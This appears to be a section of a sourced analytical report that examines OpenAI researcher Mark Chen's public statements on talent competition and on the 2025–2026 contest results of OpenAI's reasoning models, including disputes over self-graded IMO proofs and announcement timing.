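Chen's response on record is spoken. He was the guest on *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an episode of the Core Memory podcast dated 1 December. In The Atlantic article *OpenAI Is in Trouble*, Wong (2025) reports that Chen said on a podcast that OpenAI had internal models on a par with Gemini 3 and would release them soon. Wong gives this as a reason OpenAI might recover, though the article mostly argues the opposite.

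The remark resembles the end of the DeepSeek thread. Both times, a rival had just impressed everyone, and Chen promised that something as good or better was on its way. Outsiders could not test these promises when he made them, but they could later see whether a model appeared. After DeepSeek, as Wong notes, OpenAI responded with a very cost-efficient model. After Gemini 3, it released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, so Chen's "soon" was accurate.

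Gemini 3 was more awkward for Chen's thread than for his podcast remark. In January he had written that OpenAI would put more computing power into both pre-training and reasoning. The Information reported that Gemini 3 was so good because Google had improved its pre-training, and that OpenAI had recently struggled with pre-training. It added that many researchers consider better pre-training the key to improving a model's performance on subjects outside its training data. Gemini 3 therefore supported Chen's general argument that pre-training could still produce large gains, but Google had achieved them while OpenAI was having trouble with one of the two methods he had promised to pursue.

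### The competition for researchers

The labs also compete for people with this expertise. In June 2026 OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, a vice president of engineering at Google and a co-lead of Gemini, to research methods of building models. *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) cites a public post from OpenAI's leadership as confirmation, which could mean a post by Chen, Altman or somebody else.

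Chen's one surviving post defending OpenAI's hiring is his May 2025 reply to Iain Dunning, who had complained in a job advertisement of overhiring, a lowered talent bar and "orgchart chaos" at labs like OpenAI. Chen did not answer the charge of "orgchart chaos". He denied overhiring only "on research", the part of the company he runs, which leaves open whether OpenAI was hiring too fast elsewhere.

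Chen's best-known written comments about Meta come from a leaked Slack memo of June 2025, rather than a post on X. In it, he compared Meta's hiring to a burglary. He also asked staff to trust that the company's leaders had not "been sitting idly by", which suggests that some employees thought they had. The phenomenal people he had mentioned in his reply to Dunning may well have joined by then, but OpenAI was also losing researchers. The magazine Entrepreneur counted eight lost to Meta in the two weeks before the memo.

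The eight people who left made up less than 2% of Chen's organisation, if it is a 500-person lab as the Core Memory episode's description says. The alarm had more to do with who left than with how many. According to Ngo, Meta's hires included Trapit Bansal and three members of the team that helped launch OpenAI's Zurich office. When colleagues who built an office together leave together, those who stay start to wonder whether they should go too, and the memo was addressed to the people who stayed.

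## His claims about the 2025 contest results

Chen had good news to post less than three weeks after the memo about Meta. Between July and September 2025, OpenAI tried its reasoning models on four of the hardest contests in programming and mathematics, and they did very well in all four. OKX's copy of his feed includes his posts on the first two. No text of any post by him has turned up for the other two, which were the informatics olympiad (IOI) in August and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, in September.

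| Contest | OpenAI's result | Conditions | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, July | 2nd, against 12 people | 10 hours, no human help | The contest |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), July | 35 of 42 points, 5 of 6 problems | Two 4.5-hour sessions, no tools or internet | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
| IOI, August | 6th, against 330 people | 5-hour limit, 50 submissions | The contest's online track |
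| ICPC final, September | 12 of 12 problems | 5 hours, could run code, no internet | An official ICPC judge |

### Second place at AtCoder

AtCoder is a Japanese organiser of programming contests. In its heuristic division, contestants get a problem that nobody expects to solve perfectly, such as planning routes for a fleet of vans. They write a program to find the best answer they can and spend the day improving it.

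Chen wrote that models like o3 ranked among the top 100 in coding and mathematics contests, but that this was, as far as he knew, the first top-three finish in a premier contest. "There's a huge gap between top-100 and top-3!" he added.

The model led for most of the ten hours but lost to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). It came second, beating 11 of the only 12 people in the final. Those people were among the best in the world, and a program that merely belonged in the top 100 would probably have come last, so Chen's point about the gap is fair.

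His post leaves out some context. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* noted that OpenAI sponsored the event and did not reveal which model had competed. AtCoder also has an algorithm division, which requires exact solutions to mathematically difficult problems. Understanding AI says OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to compete there. The heuristic division probably suited a machine better, since a program can try small variations for ten hours without getting tired. Chen did specify the heuristic contest, but readers unfamiliar with AtCoder would not have known that this excluded the algorithm division.

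### The score at the Mathematical Olympiad

Two days later, Chen quoted a thread by Alexander Wei, who had led the work on the IMO. Chen claimed that the model had performed at gold-medal level, that it wrote its proofs in "clear, plain‑English - no formal code required", and that it was "built to reason broadly, far beyond contest problems", unlike "the narrower systems used in past competitions".

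Reporters used Wei's thread, which had the details. ZME Science quoted Wei on the rules and the score, and relied on him for the claim that this was a general model. Willison quoted Wei and Noam Brown, another member of the team. None of the coverage found for this report quotes Chen.

The IMO gives up to seven points for each of six problems, and the threshold for gold in 2025 was 35. OpenAI's model solved five problems and offered no solution to the sixth, so it needed full marks on all five proofs to get gold rather than silver.

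That made the grading important, and OpenAI had arranged it itself. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then had to agree on a score. Jackson (2025), in *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, reported that a Google DeepMind researcher and a former OpenAI chief technology officer questioned whether the claim was valid. The news report *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* cites people with inside knowledge of the process who shared the concern about self-grading.

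The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that a team's result can change dramatically if its leader gives it more time, lets several members work on the same problem, submits only the best attempt, or quietly withdraws when nothing works. He said he would not comment on any AI result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest.

The number of attempts a model makes at each problem can greatly affect its result. A hypothetical model with a 70% chance of solving each of five problems in one attempt has only a 17% chance of solving all five. If it makes four attempts at each problem and can reliably tell which ones are right, that chance rises to 96%. A lab whose model solved all five could truthfully report a gold medal in either case. Wei did not want to go into much detail about OpenAI's set-up, so outsiders couldn't tell how many attempts its model had made at each proof.

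Still, the score has held up well. OpenAI published the proofs, so anyone who could follow them could check them for mistakes. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), which otherwise plays down the result, says that the model solved the five problems without any logical gaps. Tao's objection is mostly about comparisons with students or other companies' models, and it doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct.

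By September OpenAI had a better arrangement. At the ICPC, its system sent each solution to an official judge, which evaluated it in parallel with the students' entries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. Still, a commenter on jonathanirvings's Codeforces blog wondered what the "ICPC oversight" in OpenAI's announcement had involved.

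### The dispute over announcing early

OpenAI announced its IMO result early on Saturday 19 July, after the closing ceremony but before the closing party. Google waited until Monday to announce its own. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had respected the IMO board's request that AI labs delay announcing their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received the acclaim they deserved.

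Critics said that OpenAI had taken attention away from teenagers who had spent years preparing. One of them, Mikhail Samin, wrote that the companies cooperating with the IMO had met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. (Google later got permission to go earlier.)

Brown replied for OpenAI. He said that the IMO had emailed about two months earlier to invite the company to a version of the contest using formal proofs, and that OpenAI had declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. Nobody had offered it an ordinary-language version. Before OpenAI announced its results, he had spoken to an IMO board member, who asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and it did.

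These accounts can all be true. OpenAI, which had not cooperated, heard a milder request than the companies that had, and heard it from only one person. It seems to have kept the only promise it made, but it could have asked what the others had agreed to, and a company with so many former contestants on its staff should have thought of that. Chen coaches a student olympiad team, but his post did not mention the students or the timing.

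### Proofs in plain English

The "narrower systems" Chen had in mind were almost certainly Google DeepMind's. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six IMO problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. People first translated the problems into Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. The systems then took up to three days on a single problem, while students get four and a half hours for three problems.

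Lean has a big advantage for training as well as grading. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a developer can automatically reward a model for each valid proof. No program can check a proof in English as reliably, so the developer needs another way to tell the model which attempts were good. Brown contrasted IMO proofs, which run to several pages and take experts hours to grade, with AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Wei said his team had gone beyond training on such clear-cut rewards, but OpenAI did not publish how.

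So "no formal code required" described a real achievement, but two days later, on Monday, Google announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had also scored 35, writing in ordinary language within the students' time limit. The IMO's own coordinators graded its solutions. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score and said the graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

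OpenAI's proofs were more or less in English, but Chen was wrong to call them "clear". Wei apologised in advance for his model's "distinct style" in the thread Chen was quoting. The computer scientist Ernest Davis compared the proofs to an informal talk by someone who is not very good at giving them and keeps muttering reassurances to himself. Epoch AI called the style "oddly telegraphic" and reproduced a passage that includes "impossible. So cannot. So indeed:".

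### Whether the model reasons broadly

Epoch AI also doubted that the contest showed much about the model's ability. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US mathematics team. He rated the five problems the model solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth at 50, a level that only two other IMO problems had reached since 2000.

AI systems could already solve problems in the lower range. In May, Google had announced that Deep Think had solved a US national olympiad problem rated 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use, solved the IMO problem rated 25 when testers gave it four tries, with each try chosen by knockout from 32 candidate answers. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. A model that solves everything up to 25 and fails at 50 could be better or worse than any of these. OpenAI was unlucky, since a problem rated 35 or 40 would have shown much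 more about its model's ability.

The proofs contained few surprises. The easiest problem is to work out how a set of lines can cover a triangle of dots. A person can see that, once the triangle is big enough, one of the lines has to run along a side. Removing that line leaves the same puzzle one size smaller, and repeating this reduces it to a tiny case. Both companies' models reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they could not picture the triangle. The problem rated 25 can mostly be solved by the obvious approach of trying prime numbers.

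Epoch AI credited the models with reliability, because each could submit only one answer per problem and made no mistakes in the five it solved. Epoch's analysis is a good objection to Wei's claim that the IMO demanded a new level of creative thinking. It is a weaker objection to Chen's claim, because a model can reason broadly without solving harder problems than its predecessors. Testing breadth requires looking at what else the same model could do.

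OpenAI's evidence was that it had repeatedly used related systems for different tasks. Jerry Tworek, a researcher there, said that the AtCoder result, the IMO result and ChatGPT's new agent had all come from the same reinforcement learning system, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. OpenAI trained no special model for the IOI in August, although it had done so in earlier years. It combined several general models and came sixth, The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reported. The year before, its entry had placed in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal.

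Of the four contests, the ICPC provides the best evidence. GPT-5, already on sale as a general product, solved 11 of the 12 problems, as many as the best student team. OpenAI's experimental model solved the remaining problem, which no student team solved, on its ninth submission. Google's Deep Think solved ten. Pachocki listed all four contests in a post about the ICPC, which he called the end of an intense two months.

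But contests share features that most work lacks. Their problems are short and self-contained, somebody already knows the answers, and a solution is either right or wrong. A commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* argued that even proofs are easy to verify in principle, by translating them into a formal language and running a checker. The commenter cared about tasks that are hard to verify in a different way, such as acting sensibly in the real world, and thought the IMO was no evidence about those.

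OpenAI had also prepared specifically for mathematics. Brown said the company had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data in the preceding months. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, the three-person team had set out a few months earlier to use the olympiad's problems to train a model to think for hours. This preparation doesn't make the model narrow in the way AlphaProof was. Google had also given Deep Think a collection of good solutions and some tips on approaching IMO problems. But in July 2025, people outside OpenAI couldn't test Chen's claim of ability "far beyond contest problems" because they couldn't use the model. Wei said the company had no plans to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported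 Gary Marcus's complaint that such results are hard to interpret when the company doesn't disclose its methods.

### What 2026 adds

OpenAI's models have since become far stronger, in contests and outside them. At AtCoder's finals in July 2026, the organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour people, but OpenAI's system still won. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score.

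The next day OpenAI's model won the algorithm division, which the company's models had been too weak to enter a year earlier. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the runner-up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said that the model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which was about to go on sale, with some added software that let it use more computing power.

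Mathematics is a better test of Chen's phrase because AI now solves problems that nobody had solved before. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal system's proof that a smooth flow can break down under the equations that describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether this could happen. According to the company's timetable, quoted by Willison (2026) in a post of the same title, its agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

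This is well beyond contest problems, and it shows that Chen was right about where the work was heading. It comes from a much later model, though, so it doesn't show that the July 2025 model already reasoned broadly. Because the result is in mathematics, it also gives little evidence about tasks with no proof to check.

It also changes the meaning of "no formal code required". OpenAI translated its proof into Lean only after finding the proof, but a formal version is very useful for convincing people. A few experts can read several pages of an olympiad proof and agree on a mark, but a long proof of a famous problem might take them months. A computer can check the Lean version right away, and nobody has to trust graders chosen by the company.

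Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show who deserves credit for it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after hearing about their work. When he asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them, he was told that the model did not look up user data, and he says he got no answer about training. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work and says Buckmaster's recent prompts could not have influenced the model.

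The announcement also brought back the complaint about timing. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted OpenAI's press call with the checkable proofs that Buckmaster's side had already published. OpenAI released its own proof, with the Lean version, the same day. No text of a post by Chen about the result or the dispute has turned up.
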